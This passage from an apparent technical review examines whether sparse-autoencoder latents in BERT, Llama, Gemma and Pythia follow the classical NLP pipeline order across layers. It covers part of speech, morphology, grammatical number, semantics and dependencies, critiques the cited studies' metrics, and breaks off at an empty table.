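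The percentages measure precision, but they don't show how many unit conversions in the text the latent misses or how strong the 200 activations are. A latent's meaning can also change with depth. The unit-conversion latent has the same direction at every layer, but the description that is right at layer 10 is wrong at layer 4. In lower layers, the latent is strongest on other bracketed material, such as a journal's issue number or an actor's name after a film role.

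In addition to reading examples, Yun and colleagues tested one latent by editing a sentence that strongly activates it and measuring the activation again. This was latent 35, described as "consecutive adjectives". The sentence, from a review, calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs" and produces one of the latent's strongest activations at layer 8.

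| Version of the sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral words, such as "natural" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by an unknown-word symbol | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence with a quotation mark | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues take this to confirm the description. However, removing three of the adjectives lowers the activation by 1.7, while keeping a full list but making the adjectives neutral lowers it by 3.3. If the latent represented only a run of adjectives, the second change should matter less than the first. The latent appears to combine a grammatical pattern with the language of praise and criticism, so it would be hard to assign to either syntax or semantics.

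### Repetition and biographies

The third group consists of patterns that span a longer stretch of text. To find which words matter to a latent's activation, Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method for explaining a model's output. It replaces random words with an unknown-word symbol, records the latent's activation for each altered copy, and fits a linear regression that predicts the activation from which words remain. A large positive weight means that the activation depends heavily on that word.

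Latent 297 activates on repetition. Its strongest contexts at layer 10 include an article that mentions the song title "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice, a list of airline lounges that keeps repeating "class passengers, star alliance", and a bibliography of almost identical entries. The repeated words are unrelated across these texts, so the latent seems to represent repetition itself rather than any particular content.

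Latent 322 is active at the beginning of biographies. LIME gives high weights to the person's name, date of birth, relatives and career. Yun and colleagues describe each of these as mid-level information, which the latent combines into a high-level pattern. That is a plausible account of how the latent arises, but the weights only show that its activation depends on those words, not that BERT first computed a latent for each component and then combined them.

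Yun and colleagues say that the importance-score curves for mid-level and high-level latents look alike, so they separated the two groups by reading the examples. The paper's three levels of meaning therefore correspond to only two levels of depth in BERT.

### Comparison with the pipeline order

The dictionary results support the pipeline's broadest claim, that information about single words comes before information that depends on longer stretches of text. But they support only one boundary, between latents for single words and all the others. Similarly, only the lowest boundary was well supported in Jawahar and colleagues' sentence tasks.

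For the individual steps, the latents that the paper describes give much less to go on.

| Pipeline step | Closest latents in the paper | Evidence about depth |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "Left" as a verb | Nearly separable at layer 4 |
| Constituents | Relative clauses; lists of nouns | Examples at layer 10; 98.5% at layer 6 |
| Dependencies | Possessive "'s" | Examples at layer 10 |
| Named entities | African names; US places; institutions with abbreviations | 99% at layer 4; 91.5% at layer 6; 63% at layer 10 |
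| Semantic roles | None | None |
| Coreference | Repetition, at most | Examples at layer 10 |

Different types of named entity form at different depths in BERT. One has formed by layer 4, while another is still developing at layer 10. This fits Tenney and colleagues' suggestion that the later gains for entities may come from finer distinctions between types, although institutions with abbreviations are as much a text pattern as an entity type.

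Some grammatical latents look surprisingly late. The paper lists possessive "'s", relative clauses and past tense as mid-level latents, with examples from layer 10. For past tense, this seems to conflict with probes that predict tense well from the first layer. But the paper gives no percentages for these latents at lower layers, so they may have been active on the same patterns much earlier. The past-tense latent is also narrower than its name suggests. In nearly all the examples, a magazine ranked or described something or a company released it, so the late peak could reflect this kind of sentence rather than tense in general.

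Many of the mid-depth latents correspond to no step in the pipeline. None of the edge-probing datasets has a category for a misfortune, a renovation, a unit conversion or the opening of a biography. The dictionary therefore found structure beyond the existing labels, which was Yun and colleagues' aim. However, the contexts read like encyclopedia articles, where unit conversions and biographical openings follow fixed conventions. A dictionary trained on conversations might find few of these latents.

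The paper reports a selection of latents that the researchers could describe and doesn't give their share of the dictionary. It also doesn't test constituents, semantic roles or coreference against labelled data, so the absence of a semantic-role latent from the table isn't evidence that the dictionary has none. The repetition latent might help to link two mentions of the same name, but it would not connect "Disney" with "it". Counting the latents for each pipeline step at each layer would require annotated text. *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (2023) shows one way to do this for word senses, by measuring how strongly each sense is associated with each non-zero dimension of a sparse code. Repeating that calculation at every layer with semantic-role labels would test the upper part of the pipeline directly.

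*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits Yun and colleagues with first showing that shallow layers capture low-level features and deeper layers capture high-level patterns. That fairly summarizes the latents Yun and colleagues chose to present, but they did not measure how common each kind is at each depth.

### Later dictionaries on BERT models

Deng, Tao and Benton noted in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) that earlier work had judged dictionaries by whether people could describe the latents. They wanted to test the method's assumption that a few directions are enough to rebuild each vector. They used a variant of the same sparse coding to train a separate dictionary for each layer of four small BERT models, the largest of which had eight layers.

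The main measure of sparsity is the training loss divided by $\lambda$ and by the average size of the largest activation. If the reconstruction is perfect, this gives the sum of the activations relative to the largest one. For example, activations of 4, 2 and 2 give 8/4, or 2. By this measure all layers are sparse. The embeddings are generally the sparsest, and the vectors become less sparse with depth until the last layers, where they become sparser again.

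Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold more high-level features and that the last layers keep only what the model needs to predict the next token. The same reasoning could apply to BERT, although it predicts masked words instead of the next token. Their result also makes the importance score harder to interpret. If a vector in the middle layers is a sum of more latents, each one may have a smaller activation there, so a latent could peak near the bottom or the top partly because fewer latents are active in those layers.

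*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) trained SAEs on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT-base, before and after fine-tuning it to classify film reviews, app reviews and news headlines. Each SAE had 1,024 latents, and the paper interprets the three whose activations varied most. On film reviews, the latents from the original model activate on prepositions and articles at layer 3, on general and emotional words at layer 6, and about equally across sentences at layer 12. After fine-tuning, the layer 12 latents clearly distinguish positive from negative reviews.

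The other two datasets don't repeat this apparent progression from grammar to meaning. At layer 3 of the same original model, the latents from news headlines are active mainly on emotional words, and those from app reviews show no clear focus. BERT's weights are identical in all three cases, so the differences must come from the texts and from training the SAEs separately. Nadipalli also assumed the conclusion when choosing the three layers, based on earlier work that described BERT as pipeline-like.

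Fine-tuning appears to change the early layers much more in the SAEs than in the vectors. Nadipalli found that the average vectors before and after fine-tuning are almost identical in the first layers, with a cosine similarity of about 1.0, and diverge mostly beyond layer 10. Yet the top three latents at layer 3 change from function words to words such as "cast", "plot" and "director". The averages may hide changes in individual vectors, or the two separately trained SAEs may simply have ranked different latents in their top three. A dictionary shared between the two versions of the model, like the one Yun and colleagues shared between layers, would remove that ambiguity.

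## Do sparse dictionaries place part of speech in the early layers?

In BERT, the latent that Yun and colleagues followed separates "left" as a verb from the word's other uses by layer 4. But that latent covers only one word, and every word in a text has a part of speech. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) compares the latents of Llama-3-8B with a corpus in which every word is tagged. Most of its results come from layer 30 of 32. A probe can predict the tags easily there and about equally well at every other layer, so this test does not place part of speech in either the early or the late layers. Some of the latents do change with depth, and these changes are more informative than the probe's scores.

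### Coverage

The GUM corpus contains 252,284 tokens from sources such as news, academic writing and blogs, and uses 17 part-of-speech tags. The SAE has 131,072 latents, nearly all of which are active somewhere in the corpus. For each tag, Bondielli and colleagues trained a linear probe on the latents' activations to separate words with that tag from all other words. Training penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The noun probe still uses 10,043 latents, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" uses 645.

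When the tokenizer splits a word, the probe gets the activations at the word's first piece. Bondielli and colleagues chose this piece because averaging over all the pieces might dilute the signal. In a decoder-only model, however, the vector at the first piece can't depend on the pieces that follow, so it often lacks information about an ending such as "-ness" or "-ly" that would indicate the tag. This probably lowers the scores for long and rare words.

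A probe with 10,043 weights doesn't show how many latents it takes to recognise a noun. To estimate this, Bondielli and colleagues ranked the latents for each tag by their positive weights and calculated the coverage of the top $k$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k) = \frac{\text{number of tokens } t \text{ in } T_c \text{ with } \max_{\ell \in L_c^{(k)}} a_\ell(t) > 0}{\text{number of tokens in } T_c}.$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of tokens with tag $c$, $L_c^{(k)}$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked latents, and $a_\ell(t)$ is the activation of latent $\ell$ on token $t$. Coverage is the share of tokens in $T_c$ on which at least one of the $k$ latents is active. The group for a tag is the top $k$ latents, using the smallest $k$ that reaches 95% coverage.

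Suppose a text contains 20 nouns. The top latent is active on 12 of them, so coverage is 60%. The next latent is active on 5 of the remaining 8, which brings coverage to 85%. The third is active on 2 of the last 3, which brings it to 95%. The noun group then has three latents, none of which has to represent nouns in general.

The measure has two weaknesses. It ignores what else a latent responds to, so a latent active on every token in the corpus could cover any tag on its own. It also depends on how the latents are ranked. If a latent with a large weight but few active tokens ranked second in the example, the group would have four latents instead of three.

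### How specific the groups are

Bondielli and colleagues checked for overlap on the part of the corpus that they had held out. For tokens with tag $c$, let $M_{c,c'}$ be the share on which at least one latent from the group for tag $c'$ is active. Distinctiveness is

$$D(c) = \frac{M_{c,c}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c,c'}}.$$

If the noun group is active on 19 of 20 nouns, the verb group on 10 of them, the adjective group on 9 and no other group on any, the distinctiveness of nouns is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50 + 0.45), or 0.5. If all 17 groups were equally likely to be active, the distinctiveness would be 1/17, or about 0.06.

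The average over the tags is 0.27. The right group is active on about 95% of tokens, so roughly three and a half groups are active on a typical word, two and a half of them wrong. The table shows the results for nine tags at layer 30. The group sizes are calculated from percentages in the paper, and the last column is calculated from the distinctiveness scores.

| Tag | Latents the probe uses | Latents in the group | Distinctiveness | Wrong groups active per word |
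|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 645 | 4 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| Determiner | 2,647 | 11 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Preposition | 6,511 | 16 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Pronoun | 2,623 | 20 | 0.23 | 3.3 |
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 | 0.34 | 1.9 |
| Verb | 7,404 | 52 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| Proper noun | 5,252 | 60 | 0.27 | 2.6 |
| Adverb | 5,218 | 72 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 | 0.31 | 2.2 |

The paper interprets a distinctiveness of 1 as meaning that a group is active only on its own category, but the formula doesn't imply this. The denominator of the noun score adds up the groups active on nouns, so a noun group that was also active on every verb would lower the verb score and leave the noun score unchanged.

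No single latent stands for "noun". Of the probes for nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, only the verb probe has a latent whose weight clearly exceeds the others, and the verb group still needs 52 latents to reach 95%. The 17 groups contain 498 different latents, 12% of which belong to more than one group. A single classifier that uses only these 498 latents, a small part of the dictionary, tags 87% of words correctly in cross-validation.

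Bondielli and colleagues attribute the small groups for conjunctions and determiners to the small number of words in these classes. A few latents for particular words such as "the" and "and" could cover nearly all cases without representing the category. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the noun group is less than half the size of the adverb group, since English has far more nouns than adverbs. The paper's scores cover about 29,000 noun tokens, so each of the 34 noun latents must account for more than 800 on average. These latents respond to something broader than a single word, although not necessarily to nouns alone.

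The groups are less specific in very short texts. Bondielli and colleagues wrote simple sentences such as "I see the dog" and "I walk" with 160 nouns and 20 verbs. The right group was active on 94% of the words, but only 19% of all active groups were right, so about five groups were active per word. This is partly because some latents respond to position. When "1." was added in front of a sentence, latents that had been active on the opening "I" became active on the "1" instead. Such a latent can help predict pronouns because many sentences begin with a pronoun.

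### What the word alone reveals

The latents could also succeed by identifying the word rather than its grammatical role. Three comparisons in the paper are relevant to this possibility. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the separate tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Raw vectors at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
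| Input embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, with a random tag for each word | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The paper reports the SAE probe's macro F1 as 0.97 in its text but 0.78 in its table. The lower figure must be right, because the text also reports a lead of 34 to 37 points over random tags, and a score of 0.97 would make that lead 55 points. The SAE probe appears to be the one with 498 latents, since the paper says it uses about eight times fewer features than the raw vectors, which have 4,096 numbers.

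The identity of the word plays more than a minor role in predicting its part of speech. The embeddings contain no context, so their 88% accuracy comes from the token alone, and the latents at layer 30 do no better. In BERT, Tenney and colleagues' probe reached a similar accuracy from the embeddings, 89%. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that word identity matters little because real tags are predicted more accurately than random ones. But random tags are harder to predict because similar words no longer share a tag. With real tags, a classifier can use what "dog" and "cat" have in common instead of memorising a label for each.

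The latents may contain more than word identity even though the two classifiers are equally accurate. The classifiers may be right about different words, with the one trained on latents getting some right from context and others wrong because the latents describe the vector incompletely. Layer 30 does contain more than word identity, since the raw vectors score about 4 points higher. Separate scores for words whose tag depends on context would show how much of this extra information the latents preserve, but the paper doesn't give them.

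Another control replaced some or all of the selected latents with random ones. Accuracy fell from 87% to 69% with half replaced, 49% with three-quarters and 24% with all. But selecting by coverage favors latents that are active often, whereas a random latent is inactive on most tokens and so gives the classifier no information about them. Random latents that were active as often as the selected ones would have made a fairer comparison.

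### Layers 2, 15 and 30

A result from layer 30 alone couldn't show whether part of speech arises early or late. Information persists in the residual stream, so "early" can describe only where part of speech arises, not where it is present. Bondielli and colleagues worried instead that their choice of layer might have affected their findings, so they repeated some of the tests at other layers.

They trained the probes for single tags on the SAE latents of every layer. The scores are generally stable, with a slight dip in the last few layers. This agrees with Li and Subramani's results for inflection, which also stayed easy to predict up to the top of Llama 3.1 8B. It is also compatible with the early position of part of speech in the pipeline, which Tenney and colleagues derived from the gains between layers. A probe's score on one layer also reflects information that has persisted from earlier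 layers. If the embeddings already give 88% of the tags and the raw vectors at layer 30 give 92%, only about 4 points were gained in between, and a nearly flat curve doesn't show at which layers.

The coverage analysis at layers 2, 15 and 30 shows more change.

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents in all groups together | 530 | 501 | 498 |
| Macro F1 with these latents | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
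| Average distinctiveness | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Latents in the noun group | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Latents in the proper noun group | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Latents in the preposition group | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Latents in the group for subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |

Distinctiveness more than doubles from layer 2 to layer 15, although Bondielli and colleagues describe it as stable. If the right group is active on 95% of words at both layers, about six groups are active on a typical word at layer 2 and about three at layer 15. This is the study's clearest sign of something developing with depth. Latents that help to predict a tag exist at layer 2, but most of them also respond to words with other tags. More specific latents appear somewhere in the next 13 layers, a range too wide to compare with a particular step in BERT.

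The rise in macro F1 is much weaker evidence. At layer 30, the paper reports 0.81 from one way of scoring the classifier and 0.76 from cross-validation, a difference larger than the increase from layer 2.

The group sizes also change across layers, which the number of words in a class can't explain because the words are the same at every layer. Prepositions need 71 latents at layer 2, nearly six times as many as nouns, but at layer 30 they need fewer than half as many. One possible reason is that layer 2 has separate latents for individual prepositions, while the upper layers have latents that several prepositions share. Nouns change in the opposite direction, possibly because a few very frequently active latents cover them at layer 2. Both explanations are guesses because the paper doesn't describe these latents. Training a separate SAE for each layer could also cause part of the change.

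The study tests no other step of the pipeline, so it can't show whether latents for part of speech become specific before or after latents for dependencies or semantic roles. It therefore neither confirms nor refutes the pipeline's order.

### Broad word classes in Gemma

The low distinctiveness at layer 2 resembles a finding in Gemma 2 2B. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some latents active on more than 10% of tokens are related to part of speech, mostly in layers 0 to 4 of the model's 26. Many researchers had suspected that such latents were by-products of training, because a dictionary is supposed to be sparse.

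They used about 200,000 tokens from the Brown corpus to test how well a word's tag predicts whether a latent is active. Their measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for an uninformative tag and 1 for a perfect predictor. Single categories such as "verb" predict the latents poorly. Combining nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class of "meaningful words" raises the AUC to about 0.8 for many latents in the early layers. At layer 2, one latent is active on words with a lot of content, and another, whose direction is nearly opposite, is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

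If Llama has similar latents, several groups could contain one of them, and those groups would all be active on the same words. This would explain why six groups are active on a typical word at layer 2. It would also mean that the dictionary's earliest latents for part of speech mark a coarser distinction than any of the 17 tags.

The study can't show that finer latents are missing, because it excluded them by design. Adverbs make up about 5% of the words that Bondielli and colleagues scored in GUM, and adjectives about 6%. A latent active on all adverbs and nothing else would fall well below the 10% threshold. In GUM, only nouns, verbs and punctuation are frequent enough for a perfect latent to pass. The concentration in layers 0 to 4 is also uncertain. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra latents there to variation in SAE training, because those latents barely exceed the threshold and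 disappear at a stricter one.

### Prefixes, endings and tense

Part of speech is closely tied to word form, and more studies have followed latents for word form through the layers. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) used SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 145 linguistic properties in English and Chinese, they wrote 50 sentences with the property and edited each sentence to remove the property. They looked for latents that tend to switch on when the property is present and off when it is absent. A diagram in the paper assigns morphology (word form) and basic syntax to layers 0 to 2.

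The diagram shows which properties stand out in example sentences, but the average activations of the selected latents show a different pattern. These are the English averages, with syntax for comparison.

| Layer | Morphology | Syntax | Morphology divided by syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 1.89 | 2.59 | 0.73 |

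Latents for word form are still present at layer 30, where their activations are highest. But activations increase with depth for every kind of property, so this doesn't show that the model represents word form mainly at the top. Relative to syntax, morphology is strongest at layer 8 and weakest at layer 0, which does not fit the diagram. Some of the edited sentences are also ungrammatical. To remove the plural from "I like these books", Jing and colleagues use "I like these book", so a latent that responds differently to the two sentences might detect the grammatical error rather than the plural.

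Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026), in *SLAM*, searched Gemma 2 for latents that respond to grammatical constructions, to use in watermarking text. They compared pairs of sentences for 104 phenomena, 90 of them from *LinguaLens*, and scored each latent by how much its average activation differs between the two sentences, how selective it is, and how consistent it is across subjects such as finance and sport. Prefixes and suffixes, including those that form nouns, verbs and adverbs, score highest at layer 7 or below in the 2-billion-parameter model. In the 9-billion-parameter model, which has 42 layers, they score highest at layer 8 or below.

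This is better evidence for an early position than the diagram is, because the score includes activation size. If activations grow with depth in Gemma, as they do in Llama, the affixes peak early even though the score is weighted towards the upper layers.

The same bias makes the results for tense harder to interpret. Phenomena of tense, aspect and mood tend to peak later, at layers 13 and 14 in the smaller model. Harel-Canada and Sahai searched only layers 2 to 14 of that model, so the true peak could be later still. Yet Li and Subramani could predict most inflections from the same model's embeddings. For some properties in this group, the later peak may reflect constructions that span several words, such as the future perfect. But a past-tense ending is visible in the word itself, so if its latents also peak in the middle layers, the peak can't mark where the information first becomes available.

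### Plural nouns and plural verbs

All these dictionaries describe the residual stream, which mixes the contributions of all earlier layers. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) separated these contributions by training different SAEs on the embeddings and on what each attention and MLP component adds to the stream. A latent in a component's output shows what that layer contributes. They examined singular and plural in Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and report similar findings for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

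Some latents in the embedding already respond to plural nouns, including one specific to plural nouns for people, such as "children". A different latent, in the output of attention in the fifth layer, helps the model produce a plural verb, but only when other words stand between the subject and the verb, as in "the men in the park". The model thus represents the number of a noun early and the number of the verb it is about to predict later. A probe for "plural" on the residual stream could detect either one, and its score wouldn't show which.

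The embedding can't supply the grammatical number of every noun. "Deer" is singular after "one" and plural after "two", so its number must come from a later layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected the model to use a different latent in such cases.

### When the tag depends on context

Words whose part of speech depends on the sentence would give the clearest test of the pipeline's first step, but no study appears to have followed latents for such words through all the layers of a decoder-only model. Bondielli and colleagues mention them only briefly, reporting that at layer 30 the verb group is sometimes active on nouns that have the same form as a verb, as in "the drink" and "to drink". The preceding word, which is available to Llama, makes the tag clear in both phrases, but the group still doesn't fully separate the two uses.

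The test may understate how well Llama's latents separate the verb from the noun, so this result is not necessarily worse than the one for "left" in BERT, where one latent was nearly enough at layer 4. A group counts as active if any of its latents is active. One latent for the word form "drink" would therefore be enough to produce the overlap, even if another latent in the same group separated the verb from the noun perfectly.

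For other words, the difference between the models matters more than the method. "After" is a preposition in "after dinner" and a subordinating conjunction in "after he left". BERT can use the words that follow to distinguish the two, but Llama has no access to those words at the token "after", so none of its layers can determine the tag with certainty. Subordinating conjunctions are among the harder tags for the classifier with 498 latents, and about a third of the words it labels this way are something else. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the overlap with prepositions to shared word forms and similar positions in the sentence, but the lack of access to later words probably contributes too.

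A comparison with BERT should therefore use words such as "drink", whose tag is usually clear from the preceding words. For each word, researchers could find the lowest layer at which a latent separates its two uses, as Yun and colleagues did for "left", and run a probe on the same examples. Because the word would be the same in both uses, neither method could separate them by word identity, and any result above chance would have to come from context.

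## Do dictionary latents move from word form to meaning with depth?

Part of speech is only the first step of the pipeline. The BERT result is interesting because of the claim that dependencies, semantic roles and coreference become recoverable later, in that order. Researchers who train SAEs on decoder-only models often report a similar progression, from latents for word endings and function words in the lower layers to latents for style and meaning in the upper ones. Few test the pipeline's own categories, so most of the evidence concerns a general trend rather than the order of particular steps.

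### Written explanations

The most direct way to compare layers is to have a language model describe what activates each latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) does this for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, numbered 0 to 15. It uses a separate SAE with about 131,000 latents for each layer. These SAEs decompose the output of the feed-forward network, not the residual stream, so their latents represent what that network adds.

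Andrylie and colleagues looked for latents specific to one of 15 languages. They kept a latent if it was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples in one language, and if its rate in every other language was less than half as high. Of two million latents, 540 passed, most in the middle and late layers. One language model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and another used the explanation to predict where the latent would be active in new text. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

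Andrylie and colleagues report the same progression in all the languages. Early layers have latents for suffixes, word stems, function words and punctuation, middle layers for phrases and clauses, and deep layers for discourse patterns and conversational flow. Two English latents in layer 15 seem to distinguish styles. One is most active on conversation and narrative, and the other on formal or factual writing.

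More exact layer ranges come from a single English sentence about a musician who "has been the primary songwriter" of a band. Latents in layers 0–2 are active mainly on commas and words such as "has", "the" and "of", those in layers 4–8 on phrases, and those in layer 15 on almost the whole sentence. Andrylie and colleagues interpret the layer-15 latents as recognising the overall structure of English. But their selection rule favours latents active on English and inactive on other languages, so a latent active throughout an English sentence may only indicate that the text is in English.

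The rule also excludes any latent for a rare pattern, because such a latent could not be active in 98% of examples. The progression therefore describes a few hundred latents that are active nearly everywhere in a language. Andrylie and colleagues add that many concepts from earlier layers remain in later ones, and that their description focuses mainly on what is new at each depth. A description with that focus will look like a progression even if most latents at layer 15 still concern individual words.

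In their diagram for Llama 3.1 8B, Jing and colleagues place word form and basic syntax in layers 0–2, complex syntax in layers 3–8, pragmatics (the use of language in a situation, such as politeness) in layers 8–15, and semantics and rhetoric in layers 16–31. Pragmatics comes before semantics in this order, although linguists usually treat the use of a sentence as building on its meaning.

Their own measurements do little to support the four stages. Activations grow with depth for every kind of property, so the table shows the average activation of the semantic and pragmatic latents divided by that of the syntactic ones.

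| Layer | Semantics, English | Pragmatics, English | Semantics, Chinese | Pragmatics, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

In English, semantics declines relative to syntax from the bottom layer to the top. In Chinese it rises, but most of the rise comes by layer 8. If semantics belonged to layers 16–31, it would be expected to rise relative to syntax in those layers. The values at layer 0 are rough because the activations there are tiny. The politeness latent that Jing and colleagues chose for an intervention is in layer 31, far above the range their diagram gives for pragmatics.

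Jing and colleagues' choice of sentence pairs may explain why semantic latents seem to exist so early. To remove the simile from "Her eyes shine like stars", they shorten the sentence to "Her eyes shine". This also removes the word "like", so a latent for that word would respond to the change as reliably as a latent for similes, and a latent for a single word can exist at layer 0.

### Descriptions that can be counted

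Free-text explanations are hard to compare across layers because the same pattern can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a small formal language modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. Its components range from literal to abstract.

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
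| Lexeme | All the forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Words from one area of meaning | "red", "blue" |
| Context | One of the above, but only within a topic | "Green" in "Green Party", not in "green apple" |

Components can form a sequence, such as the two fields in "a political title and then a last name", or they can be alternatives, such as the words "and" and "or".

Boggust and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write such a description for 1,000 latents at each layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, using texts that activate each latent. In deeper layers, the descriptions have more components on average, and fewer have only one. Lexemes become less common and fields more common. Boggust and colleagues see this as agreeing with Tenney and colleagues' findings on BERT.

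The formal descriptions predict when a latent is active about as well as free-text descriptions do, and they are more repeatable. When given different examples of the same latent, GPT-4o-mini produced an identical formal description 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for two free-text methods. Individual descriptions are still unstable, but this instability should affect an average over 1,000 latents less.

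The agreement with the pipeline is loose. A field is an area of meaning, such as colours or musicians, and resembles only one pipeline step, named entities. No component can express relations such as "the subject of this verb" or "refers to the same thing as". GPT-4o-mini would have to describe a latent for either relation by listing words or topics, so the trend can't show at what depth such latents occur.

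A longer description can also mean that a latent is less coherent, not more abstract. If a latent mixes unrelated patterns, its description is often a list of alternatives. One example from Boggust and colleagues includes "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then". Alternatives are among the combinations that become more common with depth, so part of the rise may come from latents that GPT-4o-mini couldn't summarise.

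### Reading a latent from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither example texts nor an explainer. They compare the encoder weights $e_j$ and the direction $d_j$ of each latent $j$ with the model's vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{in}_j(t) = e_j \cdot E_t, \qquad \mathrm{out}_j(t) = U_t \cdot N(d_j).$$

$E_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $U_t$ is the vector the model uses to score $t$ as the next token, and $N$ is the normalisation applied before that scoring. A token's input score is high if its embedding would activate the latent, and its output score is high if the latent makes it more likely as the next token.

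A latent counts as aligned with the vocabulary if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. At layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, one latent that passes these three tests on the output side has "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" among its top tokens. Liu and Deng call such latents semantic, but another latent that passes has "Ex", "EX" and "exc", which share only letters. The thresholds are medians from one reference layer, so the percentages are useful for comparing layers but are a poor measure of how many latents are aligned in an absolute sense.

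In Llama 3.1 8B, input-side alignment is very common in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. Output-side alignment starts near zero and rises steadily to more than 50% of latents at the last layer. When Liu and Deng make the thresholds much stricter or looser, the output curve keeps nearly the same shape, but the input curve is somewhat less stable.

In Gemma 2, alignment with both the input and output vectors is high in the bottom layers, lower in the middle and high again at the top, without this crossing. Llama has separate vectors for reading a token and for predicting it, whereas Gemma uses the same ones for both, so $E_t = U_t$. A Gemma latent whose direction matches the embedding of "dog" therefore gets a high output score for "dog", even if it only detects that the model has just read the word. Gemma may well have the same two phases as Llama, but this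 measure can't separate them.

Liu and Deng tested the output side by setting an aligned latent to zero on a text where it was strongly active and recording the change in the score of its top token. In 88–100% of pairs, the change was larger than for an unaligned latent from the same layer that was active at the same position. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for aligned latents, depending on the layer and model, and 0.02 to 0.13 for unaligned ones. The test doesn't apply to the input side, because removing a latent doesn't show what activates it.

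Llama retains information about the word in its upper layers, even though the latents that hold it no longer point along the input embeddings. Li and Subramani's probe could still identify most lexemes at the top of the same model.

These results also suggest another reason why descriptions grow longer with depth. Boggust and colleagues describe a latent by the texts that activate it. Suppose an upper-layer latent makes "are" more likely. It would be active after "the men in the park", "the keys to the cabinet" and many other phrases, so a description of these contexts would be long and abstract, even though the latent's effect on the output would be very simple. Upper-layer descriptions may therefore be complex partly because the same word is likely in many different contexts, even when the latent concerns only that word.

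Many latents, especially in the middle layers, align with no coherent group of tokens on either side. Some of them may affect where the next layer's attention goes. Liu and Deng treat one latent's direction as a query and another's as a key, which is how an attention head decides how much one position draws on another:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

Liu and Deng found that the size of these scores peaks in the middle layers of both Llama and Gemma. The peak is weak evidence, because they averaged each latent's scores over all keys. Attention passes the scores through a softmax, which ignores any amount added equally to all of them, so the average has no effect on where attention goes. Their interventions are more convincing. When they removed a latent that concentrates attention on a few keys, attention changed by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as when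 they removed a matched latent. But such latents exist at every depth, and they didn't test whether any of them connects a verb with its subject or a pronoun with its referent.

### Dependencies

Solinsky and Pakhomov's study of number agreement provides the closest evidence on a dependency. One of the latents they describe in Pythia-70M represents plural subjects of main clauses. In "the keys to the cabinets", both nouns are plural but only "keys" would be the subject, so this latent depends on a grammatical relation as well as the word's form. Unlike the dependency label "nominal subject", it covers only plural subjects. There may be no equally useful latent for singular subjects, because Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia marks the plural and treats the singular as the default.

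Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a reason to expect latents that combine a relation with something else. They propose that models represent a sentence as a set of fillers, such as words, each bound to a role, such as subject:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. $W$ and $b$ then map the sum to the model's vector $h$. Binding is necessary because a list of separate words and roles doesn't show which word fills which role.

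| Sentence | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
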